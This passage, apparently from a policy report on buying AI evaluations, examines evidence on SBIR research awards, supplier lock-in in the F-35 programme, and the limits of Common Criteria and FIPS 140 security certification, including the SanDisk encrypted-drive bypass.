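Howell found that a phase 1 award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), reports a rise from 10% to 19%. The awards also led to more patents. According to the National Academies, the 2017 study found an increase of at least 30% in patents weighted by how often later patents cited them, while Howell's 2019 report puts it at about 250%. I trust the direction of this effect more than its size. The 2019 report also found that an award increased a firm's employment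 by about 19% and its revenue by 15%.

Phase 2 paid several times as much but did much less. Howell found no significant effect on employment, wages or revenue, and only a modest one on patents. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of this research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell attributes this to many of the most promising firms dropping out. Almost 40% of phase 1 winners never applied for phase 2, and a disproportionate number of these had raised venture capital. The rules barred firms that had changed their business strategy or that investors mostly owned. The rule on strategy would be particularly awkward for a firm that tests AI, since it may have to abandon its original test before phase 2 begins.

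### Open and conventional topics at the Air Force

Conventional Air Force SBIR topics are very specific. One was for a durable, conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 the Air Force added open topics, under which a firm could propose any technology it thought the service might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of topic.

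The selection process was the same for both. Three evaluators independently scored each proposal for its technology, team and commercial potential, and the available budget determined how many proposals won. Price did not affect the score as long as it stayed under a ceiling. The main analysis covers 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Howell and colleagues followed them until January 2023.

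The table gives the estimated effect of winning a phase 1 award, in percentage points, and the average for all firms in the analysis.

| Later outcome | Effect of an open award | Effect of a conventional award | Average for all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | +11.4 | −8.6 | 16.6% |
| Venture capital | +11.8 | −0.6 | 9.2% |
| Any patent | +8.9 | −8.7 | 11.2% |
| Patent of above-median originality | +7.0 | −1.4 | 3.6% |
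| Two or more further SBIR awards | −0.7 | +9.3 | 3.1% |

An open award made a firm much more likely to sell to the military, raise private money and patent an invention. A conventional award had none of these effects. Its estimated effects on contracts and venture capital were negative but could easily be due to chance, and the fall in patents was only weakly significant. The increase in repeat awards was also only weakly significant, but older data support it. Among conventional applications from 2003 to 2016, winning raised the chance of two or more further awards by 5.7 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. This suggests that conventional awards lock suppliers into the programme.

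The amount of money can't explain the difference, because an open award paid about $50,000 for three months' work and a conventional award paid $150,000 for nine. Howell and colleagues think the open awards worked by revealing demand. A winner had to show that its product could be useful to a partner in the Air Force, and it could then tell investors that a very large customer was interested. For a firm deciding whether to build a product, such an award adds little to S but may add a lot to G, the margin the firm expects on government orders.

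The best-known success is Anduril, a military technology company founded in 2017. Its first government contract was an open SBIR award in 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in defence contracts. But Anduril already had venture capital and might well have succeeded without the $50,000 award. Another winner, the rocket company Aevum, received its open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract that September, which left very little time for the research award to have led to the sale.

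Conventional topics have had successes too. Ascendant Engineering Solutions won $149,000 in 2016 to work on gimbals, the pivoting supports that hold equipment steady, and sold the Air Force $7.5 million worth of them in 2018. Selling the military the technology that an award funded is closer to SBIR's purpose than winning a contract for something unrelated. The study could not systematically distinguish the two because it linked later contracts to firms, not to particular technologies. "Defence contract outside SBIR" therefore means that the military bought something from the firm, which may not be what the award paid for.

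The estimates are also imprecise, especially for defence contracts, and one of the four researchers worked for the Air Force. Still, the main differences remain under many changes to the method, including a comparison limited to the two firms on either side of each cut-off.

### Did openness help, or did better firms apply?

Almost 10% of applicants to open topics had already raised venture capital, compared with 2% of applicants to conventional topics, and more came from places such as Silicon Valley. If the firms that open topics attract simply make better use of an award, a buyer could recruit them and keep its detailed specifications.

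Howell and colleagues found that their results changed little when they controlled for a firm's age, size and field of technology. They then looked at 507 firms that had applied for conventional awards before trying an open topic. For these firms, an open award raised the chance of a defence contract by 16 percentage points and the chance of a patent by 11. It raised the chance of venture capital investment by only 6 points, and this effect was no longer statistically significant once they added controls.

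The study also compared conventional topics with one another, using software to measure how much the proposals under each topic differed. Under the narrower topics, winning an award lowered a firm's chance of a later patent by 3.4 percentage points. Under the loosest third, it raised the chance by about 4 percentage points. This result is the most useful for an ordinary buyer because it suggests that loosening a specification can help even without a fully open competition. But the looser topics did not significantly change venture capital or repeat awards.

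These tests make it unlikely that selection explains everything, but it could still explain a good deal. In a worst-case calculation, unobserved differences between the firms accounted for about half of the gap in defence contracts and venture capital between open and conventional awards.

### Firms that live on repeated awards

Critics use the term "SBIR mills" for firms that win award after award with little interest in selling a product. In 2019, about three-quarters of the Defense Department's SBIR winners had also won within the previous three years, compared with about half at the Energy Department. Howell and colleagues suggest that the Defense Department offers so many similar research contracts that a small firm can support itself on them. Repeat applicants were a minority in Howell's data on two Energy Department offices, where 71% of firms applied only once, but seven firms submitted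 more than 50 applications each.

Repeat winners also seem to benefit less from each new award. Howell's 2019 report found that the effect of an award on patents shrank by 20% with each award a firm had already won. This fits Lerner's finding that several awards were no better than one.

Defenders of the conventional programme, including Jere Glover of the Small Business Technology Council, have relied heavily on patents. Glover's 2021 report credits SBIR with forty years of success. Figures from Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025) help their case. According to a summary by Coughter, SBIR-backed firms produce three times as many patents per firm as venture-backed firms and do nearly eight times as much federal contracting, though they have 15% fewer employees. Myers and colleagues argue that the two kinds of firm pursue different strategies. In their view, SBIR lets the government invest in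 small, well-defined but risky technologies whose benefits go largely to other people. A firm could therefore do this work well for decades without growing.

I think this is a good reply to the complaint that SBIR firms stay small, but a weak one to the complaint about repeat awards. Firms with many patents may win more awards because they are good at research, so the comparison doesn't show what one more award adds. The Air Force study addresses that question directly and found that narrowly specified awards reduced patenting.

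Repeated awards might make more sense for AI evaluation than for aircraft coatings. A firm that wins a contract every year to replace outdated tests may be supplying what the government needs. It would also be more independent of AI companies, because it would depend on the government instead. However, it would not be part of a viable market, and it would be in trouble if the awards stopped.

### The lapse of 2025 and the new law

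The legal authority for SBIR expired on 30 September 2025. Senators Joni Ernst and Ed Markey negotiated for months over its renewal, according to CSIS's *SBIR and STTR Reauthorization and the Future of Small Business Innovation* (2026). President Trump signed the *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (2026) on 13 April 2026, more than six months after the expiry, and SBIR now has authority until 30 September 2031. The Air Force Research Laboratory was awarding contracts again by the end of June, according to Host's *What SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Means for AFRL Contracts* (2026).

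To address the complaint about repeat winners, the law requires every agency to cap the number of proposals it accepts from each firm, starting in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The agency can set the cap per year, per solicitation or per topic, and may waive it for up to 5% of topics. An annual cap could force a prolific applicant to submit only its best ideas, but a cap of one proposal per topic would still let it enter every competition. The law does not limit how many awards a firm can win.

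Congress also tried to close the gap between research and purchase. The largest agencies can now make "strategic breakthrough" awards of up to $30 million to firms that have already won a phase 2 award. The firm must match the award in full, from new private investment or from government funds outside the first two phases. At the Defense Department, a senior acquisition official must also commit to including the firm's product in the department's budget plans, and at least a fifth of the matching money must come from the department. These conditions come close to requiring a firm to have a customer before it gets the award, which ordinary SBIR awards have never done. They also favour firms that have attracted investors or a powerful sponsor inside the Pentagon.

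The other changes are smaller but may help more firms. Contracting officers will receive training in phase 3, including how to award a contract without a new competition, and agencies must develop model contracts. Federal purchasing records will also have to show whether a later contract uses technology that SBIR paid for. Researchers could then check whether the military bought the product it had funded or something else from the same firm, which Howell and colleagues could not do.

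### How tightly to specify an AI test

The Air Force results suggest that an agency buying an AI test should describe its problem and let firms propose the method. Under a conventional topic, the agency might request 500 questions about the rules for a welfare benefit, while under an open one it could request ways to find harmful mistakes in welfare software. The open topic might attract a firm that already tests loan software for banks and has a better method than anyone at the agency has thought of. Because it has private customers, such a firm would also need less from the government.

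Two other results suggest that this lesson holds outside the military. The advantage of open awards in helping firms win defence contracts was larger for firms outside the aerospace and defence sector. The Energy Department's topics are much broader than the Air Force's conventional ones, and its phase 1 awards helped firms even though the department did not buy their products.

But none of these studies measured whether the products worked. Venture capital and patents are reasonable signs of commercial promise, but an evaluation tool can attract investors and still miss dangerous faults. Rigby also found hardly any research on whether programmes like SBIR serve government needs better than ordinary procurement does.

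Tests also differ from most inventions in that an agency needs a common one to compare AI systems fairly, whereas an air force can use two unrelated technologies from two open awards. To make passing a test a condition of sale, the agency must choose common tasks and a common scoring rule. A firm that proposes its own test and also hopes to sell it to AI developers has a reason to propose one that their systems can pass.

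I think the agency should let firms choose their methods during the research but set strict requirements for results before it buys. It could invite any approach to finding mistakes in welfare software, then test each prototype on cases the firms have not seen, in which the errors are already known. It would learn which method works without having to choose one at the start. Once it adopted a test for all vendors, it would have to specify the scoring precisely.

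The agency also has to decide how many firms to fund. Bhattacharya (2021), in *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests*, used records of defence SBIR contracts to estimate what the research costs, how uncertain it is and how much of the gain the firms keep. He then calculated that the best contest design would substantially increase the total benefit to society, and that simple changes such as inviting more firms could capture up to half of that increase. But these changes would leave the Defense Department worse off. An agency that looks only at its own budget may therefore fund fewer rival testers than the public would want.

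## Supplier lock-in in US weapons programmes

When an agency that funds research through SBIR is ready to buy, only one firm may have a suitable prototype. In weapons programmes, dependence on one supplier can last for decades, because aircraft and ships need repairs for as long as the armed forces use them. Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter is a well-documented case. The United States has more than 800 and plans to buy about 1,700 more. *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, puts the lifetime cost of operating and maintaining the American fleet at $1.6 trillion.

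### How a buyer comes to depend on one supplier

Competition at the start of a programme does not prevent lock-in. CSBA's *Analyst* notes that the Pentagon awarded the Joint Strike Fighter, which became the F-35, competitively after long evaluations and trials. But the firm that wins the development contract then spends years writing the technical documents, deciding how the parts connect and training engineers. A rival that wanted the later repair work would first have to reproduce much of this. The government can still invite bids but may receive only one credible offer.

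If a rival would maintain a system for $10 million, but switching to the rival would cost $4 million in new documents, equipment and training, the existing supplier can charge almost $14 million and still be the cheaper choice. Attracting more bidders won't lower that price unless one of them can do the work for less than $10 million.

Much of the switching cost depends on technical data, such as engineering drawings and repair manuals. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) explains that under US law the government has unlimited rights to these data if it paid for all of the development, and narrower rights if the company paid. It also has unlimited rights to data needed for operation, maintenance, installation and training, except "detailed manufacturing or process data". Mechanics sometimes need the excluded data for a repair, so officials and contractors disagree about what the rule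 covers. The government must also order the documents in enough detail. The most complete package lets another competent manufacturer make the same item without further design work.

GAO examined five weapons programmes with known data problems and found that all five depended on contracts awarded without competition. On one Littoral Combat Ship, a repair firm would not replace a broken crane motor unless the original manufacturer was present. The Navy waited two and a half weeks, which shipyard officials considered quick. A wider Pentagon survey of more than 200 programmes found that half had gaps in data or rights that obstructed competition or in-house maintenance. Nearly half said the price for the missing data or rights was not fair and reasonable.

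### What the Pentagon did not buy with the F-35

Early in the F-35 programme, the Pentagon decided not to obtain the aircraft's technical data from Lockheed Martin, according to Air Force Times' *GAO blasts contractor-led F-35 maintenance as costly, slow* (2023). It also gave the company almost all responsibility for supporting the aircraft, according to an interview on Federal News Network. This was less careless than it now looks, because the Pentagon often preferred contractor support at the time, and a government that does not plan to repair an aircraft itself needs far less data about it.

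The choice became expensive when the Pentagon wanted to do more of the work itself. Military mechanics lack the technical data to repair serious corrosion on the F-35 themselves, so they need contractors, who are too few to respond quickly. The data Lockheed Martin formally delivers are often out of date, so the programme also pays for access to the company's own systems to see current versions.

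Military depots repair F-35 parts more than twice as fast as the manufacturers, yet the Pentagon was sending 73% of parts back to industry in 2023, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The depots could repair only 44 of 68 core components. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists three causes that GAO identified: low priority for funding, heavy reliance on contractors and missing technical data. Buying the data would therefore have helped, but the depots would still have needed money and equipment.

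### The logistics software

The F-35's logistics software, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), had similar problems. Crews use ALIS to plan missions, order parts and track when each part needs replacing. An aircraft must have complete records in ALIS before it is cleared to fly. Users at all five F-35 sites visited for GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) complained of missing or incorrect records. ALIS could therefore mark an aircraft as unfit to fly when mechanics knew it was safe. Staff at one site estimated that they spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year manually tracking information that ALIS should have recorded.

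Lock-in was only part of the cause. The programme office had also never specified in detail what users needed, and it left Lockheed Martin to lead development. But officials who wanted to take over the software told GAO they had trouble obtaining its source code. ALIS had about 8 million lines of code, and some officials thought rewriting it from scratch would take too long.

Lockheed Martin disputed part of this account. According to Aviation Week's *Pentagon Rethinks Troubled F-35 Logistics System*, Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, complained about missing data, and the company replied that the government owned the ALIS software under its contract. Both may have been right, since a government can own software and still lack the files and knowledge to change it.

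By 2019 three efforts to redesign ALIS, the F-35's logistics system, were under way. The F-35 programme office had spent $12.4 million on one, partly to avoid depending on a single contractor. The Air Force had spent $15.8 million on another, and Lockheed Martin had put $45 million of its own money into a third. In January 2020 the Pentagon announced a replacement called ODIN, which Lockheed Martin would also supply (Stone, *F-35 logistics system to be reinvented and renamed, official says*, 2020).

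The Pentagon also had no agreed way to judge a replacement. GAO recommended performance measures for ALIS in 2014, but the Pentagon did not show that it had a full process for measuring performance until April 2026. Without such a process, officials could test whether a new version was better than the last, but not whether either was good enough.

### What it cost and what the Pentagon tried next

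Between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, the share of time that American F-35s could fly and perform at least one mission fell from 67% to 44%. GAO also blames shortages of spare parts, limited factory capacity and years of underinvestment, so the fall cannot be attributed to missing technical data alone. The programme wants an extra $13.7 billion by 2031 to improve readiness. That sum does not measure the effect of missing data alone either, because over half of it is for spare parts and repair materials, and the plan leaves access to technical data unresolved.

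Programme officials told GAO that they struggled to set the targets for Lockheed Martin's incentive payments as high as the armed forces required, partly because the company had so much leverage in negotiations. From 2020 to 2023 the Pentagon paid it more than $114 million in incentives tied to readiness and the supply of parts, although both generally stagnated or got worse. Nearly half of this money depended on adjustments for problems outside the company's control. The contract allowed these adjustments, and they appeared to be valid, but they meant that the Pentagon paid for improvement it did not get.

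The Pentagon has since tried to recover some of the data. In 2022 the programme office was negotiating data rights for up to 375 new aircraft, according to Defense Daily. GAO had recommended a long-term intellectual property strategy in 2014. The programme issued one in July 2025, but GAO still considers the recommendation only partly met. The programme is now buying data piece by piece so that military mechanics can take over more repairs, but the seller knows that the programme has no other supplier.

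### Fewer contractors, but no clear rise in prices

Mergers can also leave the government with a single bidder, even before any firm has won a contract. According to the Pentagon's 2022 review of competition in the defence industry, the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, the firms that deal directly with the government, fell from 51 in the 1990s to five by 2022. At a dinner in 1993, the deputy defence secretary, William Perry, told executives that budget cuts would endanger many of their firms and urged them to merge.

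Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, measured what followed. They divided military purchases from 1985 to 2001 into 97 markets and compared those that four large mergers affected strongly with those that they barely touched. Their measure of concentration adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. If two firms with 10% each merge, it rises by

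(0.1 + 0.1)² − 0.1² − 0.1² = 0.02.

A rise of this size increased the share of spending on contracts with no competition or only one bid by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42%. It also increased the share spent on cost-plus contracts, which reimburse a firm's costs and add a fee, by about 5 percentage points. Competition did not fall in a similar way in the markets that a blocked merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman would have affected, which makes it less likely that firms merged because they expected easier contracts.

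Carril and Duggan found no sign that the government paid more as a result. The same rise in concentration reduced total spending in a market by about 9%, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Lower spending does not necessarily mean lower prices, because the Pentagon may have bought less, and the data did not include unit prices. Carril and Duggan therefore also examined 194 major weapons programmes. Those of merged firms became 1% to 2% more expensive relative to the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The estimates are consistent with anything from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 13%.

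Carril and Duggan suggest that the government's power as a buyer kept prices down. A missile maker has few other customers and wants the next contract, so it has reason not to overcharge on the current one. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. It also fits new purchases better than repairs to an aircraft the government already owns, where switching suppliers costs much more.

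### Buying data rights while firms still compete

The Army's Stryker armoured vehicle shows why it matters to seek data rights while suppliers are still competing. The Army repeatedly failed to acquire unlimited data rights to the basic vehicle, and in 2024 it awarded the original contractor a five-year support contract worth about $534 million without competition. When it bought a new gun system for the Stryker, it gave bidders credit for offering broader data rights, and they had a reason to do so because they could still lose the contract. The Army obtained a complete technical package for the gun system and its connection to the vehicle.

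The government can still obtain technical data late in a programme if the supplier wants something from it. The Navy obtained a full technical package for its F/A-18 fighter when it bought the last aircraft. It can share some of the data freely, but for new parts and safety-critical items it must offer the work to the original contractor before passing the data to another firm. A small number of officials may view 20 further specifications on request. The contractor keeps an advantage, but the Navy can use another firm if the contractor refuses the work.

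GAO warns that unnecessary demands for data raise costs and may deter firms from bidding. Officials must also check the data they receive. The F/A-18 programme inspects 5% of the documents in each delivery and returns the whole delivery if it finds an error. It has rejected 80% of deliveries because the contractor had put improper restrictions on the documents.

### Dividing a system into replaceable parts

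Another remedy is a modular open system, in which separate components connect through published interfaces. A rival can then replace one component without access to the design of the rest. The buyer therefore needs less data, but somebody still has to specify and maintain the interfaces. ALIS already consisted of separate applications, but each had its own database, and the databases sometimes conflicted.

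The Pentagon's AI office applied a similar idea to data and AI software in May 2024 with Open DAGIR. The Department of War's *CDAO Announces New Approach to Scaling Data, Analytics and AI Capabilities* describes it as a system with many vendors. DiNardo reported in *CDAO announces new 'Open DAGIR' approach to government and industry data collaboration* (2024) that the Pentagon would buy infrastructure that let it own its data, would license established applications for the whole department and would hold competitions for others. Radha Plumb, the office's head, said in the Pentagon's announcement, quoted by ExecutiveGov, that the government would own the infrastructure and contractors would operate it.

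Separate contracts should make it easier to replace an application, because a new firm can use the same data. Replacing the infrastructure operator could be harder, because its staff would know how the system works and every application would depend on that system. The Pentagon would need to require the operator to document its work and help train a successor.

*Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways that a buyer can become dependent on an AI supplier. The buyer's data may be in a format that only one platform handles well, its models may need particular software or chips, and its staff may know only one set of tools. The paper recommends open formats, regular trials of moving a system to another supplier, and contracts that give the government the code and weights of models trained on its data. It also cites Defense Secretary Pete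 Hegseth's demand in November 2025 that contractors keep at least two qualified sources for critical parts of a programme. Meeting that demand would not give the government a second contractor, because it covers only the sources of a contractor's components.

The evidence that these methods work is thin. The paper reports that one Pentagon system combined data from more than 50 sources and was available over 99.5% of the time, but it does not compare this with a single-vendor system or say what the extra flexibility cost. Two of the six authors work for GBL Systems, a contractor, and another works for a Navy engineering centre. The advice on formats and trial moves is still sensible, but the demand for unlimited rights to code and model weights could drive away firms that sell the same model to other customers.

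### Lock-in to an evaluation tool

An agency that buys AI tests could become dependent on its supplier in much the same way. The supplier might write tests in a format that only its own software can run, keep the detailed results, and report scores on a scale that nobody else uses. A rival with a better test would then struggle to win the next contract, because the agency could not compare new results with old ones.

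Suppose welfare software scored 80 on the old test last year and scores 70 on a rival's test this year. The software may have become worse, or the new test may be harder. To find out, the agency could run both tests on several systems. If the new test consistently gave scores about 12 points lower, a score of 70 would suggest a slight improvement. If the two tests ranked the systems differently, no simple conversion would work. The agency must run both tests while it still has access to the old test and the systems, which developers may change or withdraw.

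The agency should therefore require its supplier to provide the tasks, the systems' full answers, the scoring rules and the harness settings in a format that other firms can use. The settings matter because small changes to them can change a score a lot, as GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Free software such as Inspect already offers a common format, and the Pentagon has released its JATIC testing tools as open source. For secret questions, the agency could negotiate a licence like the Navy's, which would let it pass them to a replacement tester but not publish them.

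The agency should use its bargaining power to get permanent rights to the harness and the record of past results, because losing either would make it harder to change suppliers. Permanent rights to questions that soon go out of date are worth little.

A purchase requirement could spread lock-in from one agency to the whole market. If the government accepted only welfare software that scored 85 on one firm's test, every vendor would have to buy that test, and the firm could raise its price. The government would have less reason to resist the increase than it has with a missile maker, because the vendors would be paying. To avoid this, the government would have to define the required performance independently of any one product and accept rival tests shown to detect the same known errors.

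## Security products tested in licensed laboratories

Since July 2002, US agencies have had to choose tested products when they buy commercial security products for systems that handle classified information or intelligence work. This requirement led companies that sell firewalls, operating systems and similar products to pay private laboratories for testing.

Laboratories do most of this testing under two schemes. The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and more than thirty countries recognise its certificates. FIPS 140 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the chips or programs that encrypt data. A product certified under either can still be easy to break into, because the certificate covers only the parts and requirements that the laboratory examined.

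### How the rule created customers for laboratories

The National Security Agency and the standards agency NIST founded the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) in 1997 to run Common Criteria testing in the United States. According to GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), one of NIAP's five goals was to help a commercial security testing industry grow. In January 2002, shortly before the purchase requirement took effect, about 20 products had completed an evaluation. By February 2006, 127 products had completed one, and laboratories were evaluating another 142.

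The requirement probably caused much of this growth, but foreign buyers helped. By 2006, 22 countries accepted Common Criteria certificates, so a seller could use one evaluation in many markets. An AI test that several governments accepted would likewise be worth more to an AI developer than one that a single agency required.

NIST accredits the laboratories and reviews them every year. In 2006 there were ten. Each seller chose one and negotiated the fee. Validators, who were government staff or contractors, then checked the laboratory's work before NIAP issued a certificate. FIPS 140 has a similar structure. NIST writes the standard, accredits the laboratories and reviews their results with a Canadian government agency, while the seller pays for the testing.

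The seller therefore chooses and pays the laboratory, which breaks two of the three conditions of independence. Government review limits how lenient a laboratory can be on the prescribed tests, but it does less to ensure a thorough search for unknown flaws, since nobody can prescribe how hard to look. In *SoK*, Patel (2026), a former laboratory evaluator, thinks commercial pressure affects this search most. A laboratory that searches more thoroughly than its rivals takes more of its client's time and money.

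### How a seller could narrow the test

A Common Criteria evaluation begins with a document called a security target, in which the seller lists the product's security functions and specifies which part of the product the laboratory will examine. The laboratory tests only the claims in that document. In 2006, sellers could adopt a protection profile, a ready-made list of requirements for one type of product, but did not have to.

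The seller also chose one of seven assurance levels. A higher level meant more analysis and testing of what was inside the boundary, so a product could reach a high level with modest security claims. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites a version of Windows certified at level 4. Its evaluation assumed a well-managed group of users with no hostile intent, an assumption that holds for few computers connected to the internet.

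Sellers could also declare that something outside the product would perform a security function. For example, if a company's central directory checks passwords, the laboratory assumes that this check works and does not test it. Patel points out that each exclusion may be reasonable, but enough of them leave the evaluation with little substance. GAO reported that when a laboratory found a flaw in a feature, the seller could withdraw that feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it.

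The boundary of the certified part still matters after certification. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 certificate updates for products with known vulnerabilities. In several, the vulnerability was dismissed because it was outside the certified part, and the analysis behind that decision was not public. Another update, three years after certification, fixed three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product was certified.

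A careful buyer could find most exclusions, because security targets are public. But Patel says buyers rarely check, and the laboratory's full report stays confidential.

### What GAO could not establish

GAO's 2006 review contains the best evidence for the scheme. NIAP officials said that laboratories found software flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. If that average held for all 127 evaluated products, testing had led to roughly 250 to 380 fixes. Six of the seven sellers that GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed products.

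Agencies also found the certificates useful. Of the 18 that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported benefits, and 11 said the certificates helped them decide what to buy. Ten agencies had used the scheme for systems that the purchase requirement did not cover. Their voluntary use is better evidence of the scheme's value than a favourable survey answer, because they could have bought unevaluated products instead.

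But GAO could not determine whether the scheme made agencies more secure. NIAP had no measures of its own effectiveness and had not collected the laboratories' records of flaws and fixes. Officials blamed confidentiality agreements between laboratories and sellers. GAO recommended that NIAP consider publishing summary figures. The Pentagon agreed and said NIAP had started to gather them.

Counting fixes would leave out the flaws that laboratories missed. To estimate how many they missed, NIAP would need to give several laboratories the same product with known flaws planted in it, as PREFORMA's testers did when they gave file checkers documents with known faults. Any government that accredits AI testers could do this from the start, and its accreditation rules could include the right to collect results.

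Janovsky and colleagues later matched certified products to a public database of vulnerabilities. They measured correlation on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. A product's assurance level had almost no relationship with its number of known vulnerabilities (−0.02), but products at higher levels had somewhat less severe ones (−0.28). Stricter evaluation may have prevented the worst flaws, or the kinds of product that seek high levels may differ from the rest. The analysis leaves out smart cards, whose makers seldom report flaws to the database.

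### The same requirements for every product of a type

The US scheme has since abandoned assurance levels. A seller must now follow the protection profile for its type of product, with no requirements added or left out. NIAP publishes the profiles, and each comes with prescribed tests. Sellers therefore have much less freedom to choose easy claims, and an agency can compare two firewalls that have passed the same tests.

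The prescribed tests catch false claims. In one of Patel's examples, a security target lists twelve combinations of encryption methods, but the evaluator connects to the device and finds only nine. Patel also thinks the search for known vulnerabilities reliably catches simple flaws and those inherited from other software, if the seller honestly lists the product's components. Without these tests, an agency would mostly have to rely on the seller's claims.

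Standard requirements must suit every product in a category, so they favour what evaluators can easily test on all of them. Evaluators test each setting separately, but not how the settings interact. They search for weaknesses using public sources and assume an attacker with limited time and ordinary equipment. Patel cites researchers who defeated a certified card-payment terminal with a small hole in its case and a paperclip. Patel's own experience comes from one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and the paper does not estimate how common these failures are.

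A certificate also applies to only one version in one configuration. When the seller releases a security patch, the customer must either install it and run an uncertified version, or keep running software with a known vulnerability. Ten of the 18 agencies complained in 2006 that evaluated products were not the latest versions. This problem would be worse for AI systems, whose developers may change the underlying model several times a year.

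### The encrypted USB drives

In April 2008, NIST validated the controller in SanDisk's Cruzer Enterprise FIPS Edition, a USB drive that encrypts its files. SanDisk's brochure *Cruzer Enterprise FIPS Edition* used the certificate to promote the whole drive to government agencies and financial institutions. IEEE Spectrum reported that on 18 December 2009 the German security firm SySS published a way to read the drive's contents within seconds without the password.

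The attack unlocked the drive without breaking its encryption. Normally, a user typed a password into a program on the PC, and if the password was right, the program sent the drive a string of characters that unlocked it. According to an account quoted in Schneier's *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, this string was the same for every password and every drive of that type. SySS wrote a small tool that altered the program in the PC's memory so that it sent the string no matter what the user typed.

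The program was outside the test. SanDisk's *S2 FIPS DiskOnKey Controller Security Policy* (2008) draws the boundary around the controller, a small memory chip and the connection between them. It also calculates how well the password protects the data. The chance that a random guess succeeds is 1 in 62⁴, or about 1 in 15 million, and the drive locks after at most 100 wrong guesses in a row. An attacker's total chance is therefore

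100 ÷ 62⁴ ≈ 1 in 148,000.

This is well below the limit of 1 in 100,000 that the policy cites, but the calculation applies only to an attacker who has to guess, and SySS did not have to guess.

Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) quotes NIST's first response, which was that the fault seemed to lie in the software that authorised decryption and not in the module NIST had certified. That was a fair reading of the module's boundary, but it does not fully excuse the testing. Under SanDisk's policy, the controller was supposed to authenticate the user by password, but a program on the PC checked the password instead, according to NIST's *CVE-2010-0224 Detail*, an entry in its vulnerability database.

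A second evaluation had also missed the problem. Australian certifiers awarded the same drive a Common Criteria certificate on 28 September 2009, less than three months before SySS published its attack. *SanDisk Cruzer Enterprise FIPS edition Security Target* (Leiwo and Hendrie, 2009) states that the drive itself compares the password with a stored one. The Australasian Information Security Evaluation Program's *Certification Report* (2009) notes that the evaluators had to use an older software kit and could not test the login functions through the drive's programming interface. They still concluded that the drive would resist an attacker with basic skills and resources.

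Other sellers besides SanDisk were also affected. Kingston's security policy (2008) describes a controller with the same part number and boundary as SanDisk's, and Verbatim's drives had the same flaw. Because none of the certificates covered the faulty program, several gave buyers little more protection than one.

Kingston recalled its affected drives, while Verbatim and SanDisk issued software updates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure*. NIST had not revoked the certificates when Route Fifty reported the story. NIST's *Certificate #932* (2008) now lists SanDisk's controller as historical, but only because the rules on random numbers changed. SanDisk's later *Cruzer Enterprise FIPS Edition Security Policy* (2011) described the flash drive itself as the module. This widened the boundary from the controller to the whole drive,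 but the faulty program had run on the PC.

An agency buying AI could make a similar mistake if it accepted a test of the model alone. The product may add a search tool, access to case files and instructions from the vendor, and any of these could cause harm that the test would not reveal. A purchase requirement should therefore apply to the whole system as the agency will use it.

### SCAP and automatic configuration checks

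Agencies also need to check that staff have set up their computers securely. NIST's Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP) is a set of standard formats for automating these checks. A file in these formats might contain a rule that passwords must have at least 12 characters and instructions for finding that setting on a particular operating system. Any compatible scanner can read the file, check the computer and report whether it complies.

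In 2008 the White House budget office told agencies to use SCAP-validated scanners to check their Windows desktops against a common federal configuration. Accredited laboratories tested the scanners, so the requirement created customers for both the scanner makers and the laboratories.

The common formats separated the rules from the scanner that applied them. An agency could replace its scanner and keep its rules, which made switching cheaper. Scanner makers could still compete on price, speed and the clarity of their reports, but free scanners such as OpenSCAP could use the same files, so a firm could not charge much for basic checking. A common format for AI tests would probably also make switching cheaper and limit what firms could charge for basic testing.

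A scanner can check only what someone has written a rule for. It can check that a computer requires long passwords, but not whether employees share them. It could have confirmed that an agency's USB drives were on the approved list, but it would have reported no problem with SanDisk's. Checklist compliance can therefore mislead a buyer even when every result is accurate.

### The queue for government review

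The purchase requirement created work for government reviewers as well as for laboratories. NIAP lost about ten validators in fiscal year 2005, while five to seven new products entered evaluation each month. A new validator needed one to two years of training.

FIPS 140 has had a worse bottleneck. NIST began accepting modules under a new version, FIPS 140-3, in 2022, but only 19 had completed validation by about February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST then allowed provisional validation for modules submitted before 2024. In a conference talk giving the laboratories' perspective, Lawlor (2025) said this had not shortened waits much. In September 2025, 236 modules were in process at NIST, and Lawlor estimated that the programme had about 15 staff. NIST planned lighter reviews for some modules, aiming to clear the queue by mid-2026.

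It missed that target. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*, which tracks NIST's list, still counted 198 modules on 10 September 2026. Some of these were already under review, but modules can wait months for review to begin. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for a recent Amazon security module records a wait of 329 days, followed by 48 days of review and corrections. Its entry for a recent Intel module records a wait of 250 days, followed by 91 days in review.

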